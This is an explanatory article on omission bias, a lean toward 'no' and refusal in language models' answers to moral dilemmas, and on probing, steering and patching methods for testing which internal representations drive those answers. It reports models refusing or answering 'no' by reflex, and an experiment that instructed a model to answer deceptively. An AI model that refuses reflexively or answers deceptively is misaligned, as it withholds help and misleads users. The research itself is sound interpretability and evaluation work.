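# Internal representations of action, causation and harm behind language models' moral verdicts

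## Background on moral dilemmas and the patterns in models' answers

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments in moral philosophy in which someone can save several people by harming one. Philippa Foot introduced it in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed much of its present form in the 1970s and 1980s. Psychologists later used the cases to study which features of a situation affect people's moral judgments. More recently, researchers have presented the same cases to large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

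A language model's *verdict* is its answer when someone asks whether pulling the lever is acceptable, or which of two options to choose. Verdicts often depend on more than the number of deaths. Many models judge a harmful act more severely than an omission with the same result, although nobody wrote that tendency into them as a rule. It arises from a computation over thousands of numbers per word, and what those numbers represent is an open question. They might encode who acts, who causes what, with what intention and who is harmed, and the verdict might follow from that information, or it might have a much simpler source.

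### Same deaths, different acts

In the *switch* case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the *footbridge* case, the trolley is again heading for five people, but the bystander is on a bridge over the track next to a large stranger. Pushing the stranger off would stop the trolley but kill him. Both are *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which the choice is between one death and five. In earlier experiments, people were less willing to sacrifice the one person in the footbridge case. *A moral Turing test* builds on those experiments.

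The switch and footbridge cases differ in the act. In the switch case, the death is a *side effect*. The bystander foresees it, but the five would survive even if the side track were empty. In the footbridge case, the death (or at least the body on the track) is a *means*, because the plan fails without the stranger. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, draw the difference as two small causal graphs. For a side effect, one arrow runs from the act to the rescue and another from the act to the harm. For a means, a single chain runs from the act to the harm to the rescue.

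Pushing also involves *personal force*, meaning that the agent's own muscles deliver the harm to the victim. Harm can be a means without personal force. If a lever opened a trapdoor under the stranger, the death would still be a means, but there would be no shove. The classic pair therefore changes two things at once, and a model that answers the two cases differently could be responding to either. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) label the two factors separately. They took 62 moral stories from four psychology papers and had experts label each for five factors, including the causal role of the harm, personal force and whether the harm was avoidable.

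*Commission* is causing a result by acting, and *omission* is letting it happen by not acting. Isolating this distinction requires two cases with the same result, which the agent causes in one and lets happen in the other. Comparing switch with footbridge does not isolate it, because pulling the lever and pushing the stranger are both commissions. Comparing pulling the lever with standing still does not either, because the two lead to different numbers of deaths.

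Consequentialists evaluate an act by its results. Utilitarians, the best-known kind, add up everyone's well-being impartially, so if five lives outweigh one, the bystander should pull the lever and should also push the person off the bridge. Using someone as a means, using personal force, and acting rather than failing to act matter only if they change the results. For example, a society in which strangers push each other off bridges might be a worse one to live in. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better outcome. Many of them think the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to rescue, so they give acts and omissions different weights. Many also think it is worse to use a person as a mere means than to foresee that person's death, so they allow pulling the lever but forbid the push, though some would forbid both. Personal force affects people's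 judgments, but hardly any theory in either camp counts it as a reason in its own right.

### Omission bias in models' answers

In an early controlled test by Fränken and colleagues, whether an agent caused harm by commission or omission made no clear difference to the moral judgments of GPT-4 or Claude 2.1. The researchers had GPT-4 fill in causal templates to write 50 scenarios, each in eight versions that varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, and whether it came from commission or omission. In one scenario, an architect named Noor renovates a park, which deprives the neighbourhood of it for a while. In the omission version, Noor does not stop a colleague from renovating it. One hundred people and the two models rated ten of the scenarios for whether the agent's conduct was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. Both models, like the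 people, gave lower permissibility and higher intention ratings when the harm was a means and when it was avoidable.

The human participants did not show the expected preference for omission either. Their contrast on permissibility was 0.08 in favour of commission (95% credible interval 0.02 to 0.15), so if anything they were slightly more lenient toward acting. The researchers used only mild harms in this experiment because severe ones tend to mask other factors, but a harm like a closed park may be too mild to make people very reluctant to act. The models' null result is therefore better evidence about the ten scenarios than about the two models.

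Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, had models decide what to do or advise someone who was deciding, whereas Fränken and colleagues had asked for ratings of conduct already finished. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes the four studies by Cheung and colleagues. In the first, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1-Instruct and 285 people from a representative US sample answered 13 moral dilemmas, on matters such as assisted suicide and whistle-blowing, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good. In the dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than the people did, whether or not the action would have broken a moral rule. This pattern is hard to read as deontology, because deontologists object to actions that break rules, not to action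 in general.

The second study reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions and found another bias, a tendency for models to favor the word "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Models tended to contradict themselves by answering "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. People's answers stayed fairly stable across the rewordings. According to the abstract of *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, both biases appeared again in a preregistered third study with 491 participants and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

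In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version, which Meta had fine-tuned, showed both biases strongly. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The biases therefore likely come from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, at least in this model family. The comparison doesn't show what that training changed. It could be how the model evaluates acts or just how readily it approves of anything.

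In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize this work for using only 13 paired vignettes, testing only conflicts between utilitarianism and deontology, taking items from studies of humans without an explicit procedure for choosing ones likely to show the bias, covering few model families, and not trying to reduce the effect. Their own benchmark, OMIT, has 218 scenarios, each in two frames. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is present. In the action frame, the friend waits for an instruction, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the omission frame, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Answering "no" means not intervening in either frame, but the deer lives on in pain in the first and dies quickly in the second.

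A model that chooses by the result, whichever result it favours, must therefore give opposite answers to the two questions. Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias, two "yes" answers as action bias, and one of each as consistent. They gave eight models a forced choice without letting them reason first, and later added five more models.

| Model | Omission bias (no, no) | Action bias (yes, yes) | Consistent |
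|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
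| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model shows less omission bias. Size may not be the reason, since the training also differs. Gemini 2.0 Flash shows almost no omission bias, but it errs in the opposite direction, toward intervening, in more than a fifth of the pairs.

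Lee and colleagues chose the scenarios to be hard, which affects the absolute rates. They started from 680 ambiguous dilemmas in an older collection, had GPT-5 write the two frames, and then had GPT-4.1-mini answer each frame in five philosophical roles (a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist). They kept a scenario only if at least one role consistently favoured one outcome and at least one other consistently favoured the opposite. The first eight models average 30% omission bias on the selected scenarios, compared with about 17% on an equally large random draw from all 657 usable scenarios. For the five later models, the figures are 16.6% and 7.5%. The lower figures are better estimates of how often models show the bias on ambiguous moral questions in general.

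The paired frames leave another flaw in place, which is that "no" is the passive answer in both OMIT frames. A model with the lean toward the word "no" that Cheung and colleagues found would score as omission-biased even if its answers did not depend on whether an option involved acting. Models also lean toward "no" outside moral questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for the human habit of agreeing with whatever a survey asks, and instead found a preference for "no" whether that word signalled agreement or disagreement. In English, switching from neutral A/B options to yes/no raised the number of "no"-equivalent answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Separating the two biases requires a third wording in which "yes" is the passive answer, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?"

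Reasoning before answering changes models' verdicts considerably. When Lee and colleagues let the first eight models think step by step, average omission bias fell from 30% to 14%, while action bias rose from 6% to 14%. Having the models state a general moral principle first lowered omission bias to 21% on average, although it rose from 49% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Omission bias rose to 40% when models gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, and to 57% when they had to imagine the reversed situation. Lee and colleagues suspect that an early "no" commits the model, and that the later steps rationalise it. A verdict read from the first word of an answer and one given after a page of reasoning are therefore different measurements, and they may have different causes inside the model.

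### What the answers leave open

Three accounts could explain these patterns. In *outcome scoring*, the model computes the verdict only from how good or bad the results are, for example from the number of deaths. In *text matching*, the verdict follows words or templates that go with approval or disapproval in the training text, whatever situation they describe. In *act-based evaluation*, the model computes the verdict partly from what the agent does, causes and intends. Omission bias counts against pure outcome scoring, because the two frames of an OMIT pair contain the same two outcomes and an outcome scorer should choose the same one in both. It does not distinguish text matching from act-based evaluation, because verbs like "kill", "push" and "report" could shift a verdict toward "no" through the words they appear with in the training text, and the resulting answers would look just like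 respect for the line between doing and allowing.

Single words can have effects this large. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took everyday sentences that carry no moral duty, added a modal expression ("must", "ought to", "should" or "have to"), and asked models whether each sentence expressed an obligation. GPT-4o classified 2% of the sentences as obligations without the modal expression and 98% with it. The share rose from 1% to 86% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 0% to 54% for Llama-3.1-8B. "Must not" had about the same effect as "must". Averaged over the models, "must" had the strongest effect on these sentences, at 86%, and "have to" the weakest, at 64%.

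Part of this effect reflects a correct reading of the grammar. "Must" is a deontic word, so a linguist asked whether a sentence containing it is deontic might also say yes. Park and colleagues have two replies. The effect persisted when they asked instead whether the sentence was an obligation or whether it mandates compliance in all cases. The modal word also affected people much less. On a scale from 0 to 5, adding it raised human ratings of the everyday sentences from 1.90 to 3.33 and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90. These are judgments about obligation in single sentences, so they do not show that a modal word would change a choice in a sacrificial dilemma. But a prompt that asks "Should I push?" contains one of these words, and if rewording the prompt changes the verdict, that word alone could be the cause. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*,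 found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers, and concluded that earlier claims about the models' moral judgments do not stand.

A second source of error is mistaking refusals and unclear answers for moral verdicts. In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers to trolley cases than GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test and then varied the prompt. The original prompt reminds the model that it knows the trolley problem, asks "Should I pull the lever?" and demands a yes or no together with the number of people who will die. GPT-4o answered "yes" 14% of the time and gave a clear "no" about as rarely. In 69% of all replies it refused or gave no clear answer, so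 the low rate of "yes" answers does not show that it favored the deontological option. GPT-4o said "yes" 100% of the time when Himmelreich spelled out the scenario instead of naming it, and 99% of the time when he asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?"

Himmelreich thinks the model refused because the advisory wording, "Should I", triggered its safety behaviour. But by his description, the version with the full scenario changes only the opening reference to the trolley problem, so it seems to keep "Should I", and yet the refusals disappeared. The cause may instead be the combination of advisory wording and a bare mention of the problem. He also treats the reworded prompts as equivalent, but they are not quite, since an act can be permissible without being what one should do. Neither problem undermines his main point that GPT-4o's low score on the lever case measured its willingness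 to answer.

Refusal can express a moral judgment in other settings. In Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 everyday dilemmas by Benedict Brady that The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes, Claude models refuse tasks rather than lie, so refusing is itself the dutiful choice. Himmelreich considers the objection that refusals in the trolley case also carry moral content, and rejects it. GPT-4o often discussed the dilemma at length after its refusal phrase, and its "yes" rate on an unchanged prompt fell from 30% to 14% within nine days in March 2026, on the same model version. A moral conviction would not explain that drop, but a change in OpenAI's filtering or serving software would. Models with openly published weights avoid this problem because anyone can run them on their own machines. Experiments on the models' internals can also help separate harm from refusal.

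One contrast in Himmelreich's data held up under rewording. GPT-4o endorsed pushing the stranger in 0% of its answers under all four prompts, including the two where it almost always endorsed pulling the lever. Scoring outcomes cannot produce this contrast because the deaths are the same in both cases, but matching text can, since philosophers, psychologists and students have written about the footbridge for decades and mostly report that people say no. GPT-4o-mini's answers are a reason not to infer moral views from any of these results. It endorsed the push 0% of the time when the question in the fully described prompt was what to do, and 92% of the time when the question was whether pushing is permissible. On the lever, it answered "yes" even in a variant that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

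### From prompt to verdict inside a transformer

If a model's outputs don't show what causes them, researchers can next examine the computation that produces them. All the models named so far are transformers, neural networks that process a prompt in a fixed series of steps.

The model first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that turns up often in this research, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector at one token after one layer is a *hidden state*. Each layer adds something to it and leaves the rest in place, so researchers also speak of a residual stream that runs from the bottom of the network to the top. With some rescaling steps left out, the hidden state $h$ at token $t$ changes in layer $\ell$ as follows:

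$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{a} \mathrm{head}_a\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big) + \mathrm{MLP}(\cdot)$$

The sum in the middle runs over the layer's *attention heads*. Each head assigns a weight to every token up to and including the current one, takes a weighted average of information from their hidden states, and writes the result into the current token's hidden state. Information moves between tokens only through heads. At the word "pushes", the hidden state starts with only that word's own vector (and, in some models, its position). If it later reflects that the bystander is doing the pushing, some head must have brought in that information from earlier in the sentence. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's hidden state separately after the heads have run.

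At the last token of the prompt the model turns the final hidden state $h_T$ into a score for every token in its vocabulary, by taking the dot product of $h_T$ with a vector $u$ that belongs to that token. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. For a yes-or-no question the verdict then comes down to one number, because everything that the two probabilities share cancels out:

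$$\log \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})} = (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}) \cdot h_T$$

Nie and colleagues measured verdicts in roughly this way when a model's probabilities were available. They rescaled the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to sum to one, and counted anything between 40% and 60% as ambiguous. This gives more detail than the printed word because it also captures shifts that don't change the answer, such as a drop from 95% to 65%.

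In the formula, a general lean toward "no" and a judgment against acting both push $h_T$ in the same direction, so they are hard to tell apart from the model's answers alone. They could look quite different earlier in the computation. A general lean toward "no" should appear on any yes-or-no question, whereas evaluating the act requires attention heads that combine information about the agent, the verb and the victim before the last token. Researchers look for such differences by using simple classifiers to read properties from hidden states, and by altering or swapping those states while the model runs.

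When a model writes out its reasoning first, the same process runs once per token, and each new token becomes part of the input for later ones. A tentative "no" early in the reasoning is therefore part of the input to the final verdict. This fits what Lee and colleagues suspected about the instructions that made omission bias worse.

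## How a representation is found and how its use is tested

Text matching, outcome scoring and act-based evaluation make different predictions about the verdict when a researcher keeps the prompt fixed and changes only the part of the computation that encodes whether the agent acts. To test these predictions, the researcher has to find that encoding in the hidden states, change it and measure the verdict.

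### What each account predicts

Suppose one direction in a model's hidden states, the agency direction, tracks whether an agent causes something or lets it happen. A researcher gives the model a prompt in which a guard pushes a stranger off a bridge, and weakens the agency direction while the model processes the prompt. The hidden states become more like those for a prompt in which the guard stands by while the stranger falls, although the actual wording and the number of deaths stay the same.

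If the model evaluates acts, the change should make its verdict on the push milder, by about the original difference between its verdicts on pushing and standing by. The same change should have almost no effect when the guard pushes an empty cart, because that push causes no harm. Strengthening the direction should make the verdict on a harmful omission harsher.

If the model's verdict depends only on outcomes, it should not change in any of these cases. The model may still encode who acts, since that information helps it continue a story sensibly.

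The effect of changing the direction is harder to predict if the model is matching text, because it depends on what the direction encodes. If the verdict follows the word "push" and the researcher has changed a more abstract encoding of action, the verdict stays the same. But the supposed agency direction may be a direction for words like "push" and "kill". Weakening it would then soften the verdict wherever those words appear, including the case of the empty cart. This is a realistic worry because a single "must" can shift models' judgments of obligation considerably. If the model instead matches whole phrases from the famous cases, only unfamiliar wordings can reveal this.

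Nothing stops a model from doing all three at once. As a rough sketch, write $s(x)$ for how acceptable the model rates the conduct in scenario $x$:

$$s(x) \approx c + w_{\text{out}}\,O(x) + w_{\text{act}}\,A(x)\,H(x) + w_{\text{text}}\,T(x)$$

Here $O$ is the value of the results, $A$ is 1 if the agent acts and 0 if the agent lets things happen, $H$ is the amount of harm, $T$ is how strongly the wording favors approval, and $c$ is a general bias toward "yes" or "no". A pure outcome scorer has $w_{\text{act}} = w_{\text{text}} = 0$. The weights could also differ between scenarios. For example, the text term could dominate in the footbridge case and matter less in a case nobody has written about. It is therefore useful to ask how much of a given verdict comes from the product $A \cdot H$, which is large only when the agent acts and someone is harmed.

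Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, take three conditions for representation from philosophical theories. Applied to agency, these conditions say that a pattern in a model's hidden states represents agency if it carries information about agency, affects the model's behaviour in a way that fits the task, and can be wrong. Errors can help test whether the model's verdict depends on such a pattern. For example, a long sentence full of pronouns may lead the model to encode the wrong person as the one who pushed. If the verdict depends on that encoding, the model should then blame the wrong person.

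### Reading a property from hidden states

The usual tool for finding an encoding is a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property from hidden states. To build one for agency, a researcher writes some scenarios in which the agent acts and some in which the agent lets things happen, runs the model on all of them, and records the hidden state $h$ at one layer and one token, often the last. Each hidden state gets a label $y$, which is 1 for an act and 0 for an omission. A logistic probe then estimates

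$$P(y = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that make the known labels most probable. The probe has one weight for every number in the hidden state, so 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. With only a few hundred scenarios, that many weights can fit almost any labelling, including a random one. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and score the probe on scenarios left out of the fitting.

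A simpler method subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{act}} - \bar{h}_{\text{omission}}, \qquad \hat{v} = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This *difference of means* needs no fitting, and the dot product $\hat{v} \cdot h$ measures how far a hidden state lies toward the "act" side. However, $v$ captures everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the sentences about acts are longer, $v$ partly encodes length. Minimal pairs, prompts that differ only in the property under study, reduce the problem, though an act and an omission can hardly be described in exactly the same words. Difference-of-means vectors also include directions in which small changes badly disrupt the model, and these typically account for 1–5% of a vector's squared length, according to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026).

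A probe that works on new scenarios shows that the property is *decodable*, meaning that someone can recover it from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough decoder might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. The new scenarios also usually resemble the ones used to train the probe, so the probe may rely on a coincidence in that data. For this reason, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, calls success on data like the training data "weak decodability".

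Probe results from language models are especially hard to interpret because the prompt already contains the answer. A probe that detects in the hidden states that a guard pushed someone may only be detecting the word "pushed". *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that a flexible enough probe can recover any property that follows from the input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the property is absent, because it only shows that a linear classifier could not read the property at that layer and token.

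### Baselines for probes

One baseline measures what the probe can learn by brute force. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had probes learn arbitrary labels as well as real ones, and defined a probe's selectivity as the difference:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real labels}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random labels}}$$

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that linear probes tend to score high on selectivity and more flexible probes low, which is one reason researchers prefer linear ones. (For interventions, selectivity instead means how much more an intervention changes the cases it should change than the cases it should leave alone.) *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats a high score as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property. This is correct,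 but they might encode it only as vocabulary, which a comparison with random labels cannot detect.

Checking whether a probe's accuracy comes from the wording alone requires a classifier that sees the text and never the model. The standard choice is TF-IDF with logistic regression, which represents each text by its word counts, gives less weight to words that occur in many texts, and ignores word order beyond short phrases. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports both a text-only baseline and a shuffled-label baseline for a probe that sorts descriptions into ten emotions. The best probe, at layer 11, reaches 63.6% accuracy, where chance is 10.0%. That is 53 points above a probe trained on shuffled labels, which gets 10.6%. But word counts alone reach 54.6%, and a probe on the token vectors before any layer has run reaches 54.5%, which leaves only about nine points for the computation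 in the layers to explain.

The choice of text baseline can reverse a conclusion. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) tested whether hidden states encode how strong the evidence behind a medical claim is. The probe beat a baseline built from the claim's length, its hedging and the frequency of its words by 11.3 points. A study with only that baseline would have reported that the hidden states encode evidence strength. But a TF-IDF classifier scored 78.9, higher than the hidden states, and adding the hidden states to it did not improve the result for any of the 22 models.

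Word counts are enough to detect some properties of a text but not others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only word counts, detected toxic text almost as well as methods that use hidden states (0.90 against 0.93 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect). On sentiment it reached only 0.83 against 0.97, because a phrase like "not bad" differs in meaning from its separate words. Some moral properties should behave like sentiment. "The guard pushed the stranger" and "The stranger pushed the guard" contain the same words, so a classifier that uses only word counts cannot identify who did the pushing. It can more easily separate acts from omissions, since omissions usually come with words such as "lets", "allows" or "does not".

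One remedy is to test the probe on texts whose wording suggests the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that sort user requests by the capability they need. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 60% of the time, compared with 36–39% for the text classifiers. A similar test for moral verdicts could use a sentence like "The guard did nothing to loosen his grip on the stranger's throat", which describes a killing in words that suggest an omission. A probe that labels it an act is using more than the words "did nothing".

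*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns this reasoning into a rule that researchers should report the probe's peak accuracy minus the strongest baseline's, and count only the surplus as evidence about the model. The rule is good, but the peak is the highest accuracy across many layers, which favours the probe unless the researcher picks the layer on separate data.

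### Scoring a verdict and changing the hidden state

Testing interventions requires a sensitive measure of the verdict, and the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" can serve as the score $s(x)$. At 0 the two answers are equally likely. At +2.0, "Yes" has 88% of their combined probability, and at −2.0 it has 12%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend measures of this kind because the effects of most interventions roughly add up on this scale, whereas probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. But the log-odds only compare "Yes" with "No" and don't show whether some other answer is more likely. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, compared two names this way in a model early in its training, and on 98.67% of the prompts neither name was the model's most probable next word. The log-odds can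 be computed even when a model is about to refuse, so it helps to check the total probability of "Yes" and "No" as well.

*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{v}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how hard to push and which way. If the verdict changes, the push was sufficient to change it, but the model need not rely on that direction when nobody is steering. At the last token after the last layer, the reason is easy to see. Leaving out the final rescaling, the log-odds there are the dot product of $h$ with $u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}$, so steering changes them by

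$$\Delta s = \alpha\,(u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}) \cdot \hat{v}$$

This formula does not include the prompt, so adding a direction that points slightly toward "Yes" increases how acceptable the model judges murder and gardening by the same amount, whatever label the researcher gave the direction. Steering at an earlier layer leaves more of the network to process the change, so the effect can depend on the scenario. Only effects that differ between scenarios can be evidence about how the model evaluates acts.

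*Ablation* by projection removes a direction instead of adding to it:

$$h' = h - (\hat{v} \cdot h)\,\hat{v}$$

After $\hat{v}$ is projected out, every hidden state has the value zero along it, so later layers can no longer use differences along that direction. If the gap between the verdicts on acts and omissions shrinks, the gap depended on that direction, which is evidence of necessity. If nothing changes, the model may hold the same information along other directions. Iterative nullspace projection addresses this by repeatedly training a new probe and projecting out its direction too. Zero also may not be a neutral value. If ordinary hidden states all have a large component along $\hat{v}$, removing it may disturb the model for reasons unrelated to agency.

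Researchers can combine removal with a prediction about which way the model's behavior will change. Millière and Buckner describe a test of whether BERT, an older language model, uses the boundaries of relative clauses to choose a verb form. In "The keys that the guard drops are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", not "guard". The researchers found directions that encode whether a word lies inside the clause, and pushed the hidden state to either side of the boundary. If BERT uses the boundary, one push should increase agreement errors and the other should reduce them. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce both effects.

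A single experiment can combine removal and steering. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes a test called recovery, in which the researcher removes a property completely, puts back only the candidate activity, and measures whether the behaviour returns. This is a stricter test of sufficiency than steering an otherwise intact model.

*Activation patching* needs no direction at all. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves its hidden states, runs it on a target prompt, and then runs the target prompt again with one saved state in place of the original:

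$$h_t^{(\ell)}(x_{\text{target}}) \leftarrow h_t^{(\ell)}(x_{\text{source}})$$

The effect is $s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{target}}$, the change in log-odds. Zhang and Nanda (2023) also recommend this measure in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Suppose one prompt describes a harmful act and the other a matching omission. Copying a state from the act prompt into the omission prompt tests whether that state is sufficient to produce the harsher verdict. Copying from the omission prompt into the act prompt tests whether the original state was necessary for that verdict. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If two states carry the same information, replacing only one may leave the verdict unchanged, even though either would be sufficient to produce it.

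Patching moves the whole hidden state, including the verb, the tense and anything else the model stores there, so even a large effect may not come from the content the researcher meant to transfer. Dahiya and Blondin showed this with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in training, the models they studied prefer "John". When the researchers replaced the hidden state at the second "John" with one from a sentence that had "Alice" there, the log-odds of the correct name rose by 0.953. A random vector of the same size raised them by 0.920. So nearly all of the effect came from destroying the original hidden state rather than from the new name.

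The same researchers did show a transfer of content in a narrower experiment. They changed only the input to a chosen set of attention heads at the first "John", so that the heads received the other name. In the official 160-million-parameter model, the original name's score fell by 2.0 and the substituted name's score rose by 2.3. The same standard would suit moral scenarios. Swapping the encoded agent should shift the blame to the new agent, not just make the verdict generally milder or harsher.

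### Controls for interventions

In steering and ablation too, a direction has to have a larger effect than random directions of equal size, and preferably a larger effect than a direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels. Apparent results often disappear when compared with these controls. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a small network that refines its answer over repeated steps, and found that removing the directions identified by probes had a weak effect on performance, or no more effect than removing random ones.

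Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied the control to smaller components of the hidden state. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true, and used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a hidden state as a weighted sum of many learned vectors called features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with an existing truth probe, and separately by how strongly the model's True/False answer responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both flipped 13% of the answers, while removing 16 that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random features flipped 1%. A feature's label also needs testing, because the feature may respond to a single cue word.

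A strong enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the likely reason, which is that later layers then receive hidden states unlike any they met in training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds the same idea into a model of why capability falls as steering grows stronger. Researchers can check for this by comparing the size of the push with the usual size of the hidden state, and by checking that the steered value stays in the range that ordinary prompts produce:

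$$\alpha_{\text{rel}} = \frac{|\alpha|}{\text{median}\,\lVert h \rVert}, \qquad z = \frac{\hat{v} \cdot h' - \mu}{\tau}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\tau$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\hat{v} \cdot h$ over ordinary prompts. Unlike a $z$ of 20, a $z$ of 2 is still fairly normal. The output also needs checking. Tiwari and colleagues interpreted an effect only when the model still answered "True" or "False", which it did every time. Their ablation of the shared features removed only 5.7% of the hidden state's size on average. In longer answers, the problem can be visible in the text. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering toward compassion lengthened responses from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens at high strength.

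Steering too weakly can instead miss a real effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a probe that identified whether a statement was true with 100% accuracy, although steering along the same direction had no orderly effect at strengths up to 8.6% of the median hidden-state size. However, the model already gave no truthful answers in the situation tested, so the experiment could detect only an increase. The same difficulty arises when a model is nearly certain to answer "No" to a moral question and a researcher looks only at the printed word. Log-odds help because they can still change.

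Steering vectors also tend to work on the prompts that produced them and fail on others. Their effect varies with the concept, the prompt template, the dataset and the layer, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) summarises. Researchers should therefore build the direction from some templates and test it on different ones. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes the direction from half of 100 items and tests it on the other half. This is a weaker test than splitting by template, because two items from one template share most of their words. The paper also includes a run with $\alpha = 0$ to catch differences that steering did not cause.

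### Readable information that did not correct errors

*Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of risky choices, argues that reading and steering together make a stricter test than either alone. Two findings from outside morality show how much the results of reading and steering can differ.

One example is again from Dahiya and Blondin, who worked with Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. At an early stage, the 160-million-parameter Pythia chose the correct name over the repeated one only 31.7% of the time, worse than guessing. A linear classifier could read from the hidden state at the second "John" whether the name had appeared before. Subtracting the direction for "repeated" lowered accuracy to 29.0%, and subtracting it at four times that strength lowered accuracy to 23.0%. Shuffled-label, orthogonal and random directions of the same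 size left accuracy roughly unchanged. These results count against the simple explanation that the "repeated" signal was pushing the model toward the repeated name, because subtracting it should then have raised accuracy.

So the direction did affect the answer more than the controls did, but its effect was the opposite of what the explanation implied. It may even have helped the model a little. The error came at least partly from attention heads that copied the repeated name. When the researchers replaced the output of 21 such heads with its average over other prompts, the log-odds of the correct name rose by 0.804. They fitted and tested the direction on the same 300 prompts, so the evidence that it was readable is weaker than it would be with new prompts. This does not weaken the finding that the correction failed, since overfitting should, if anything, have made the correction look better.

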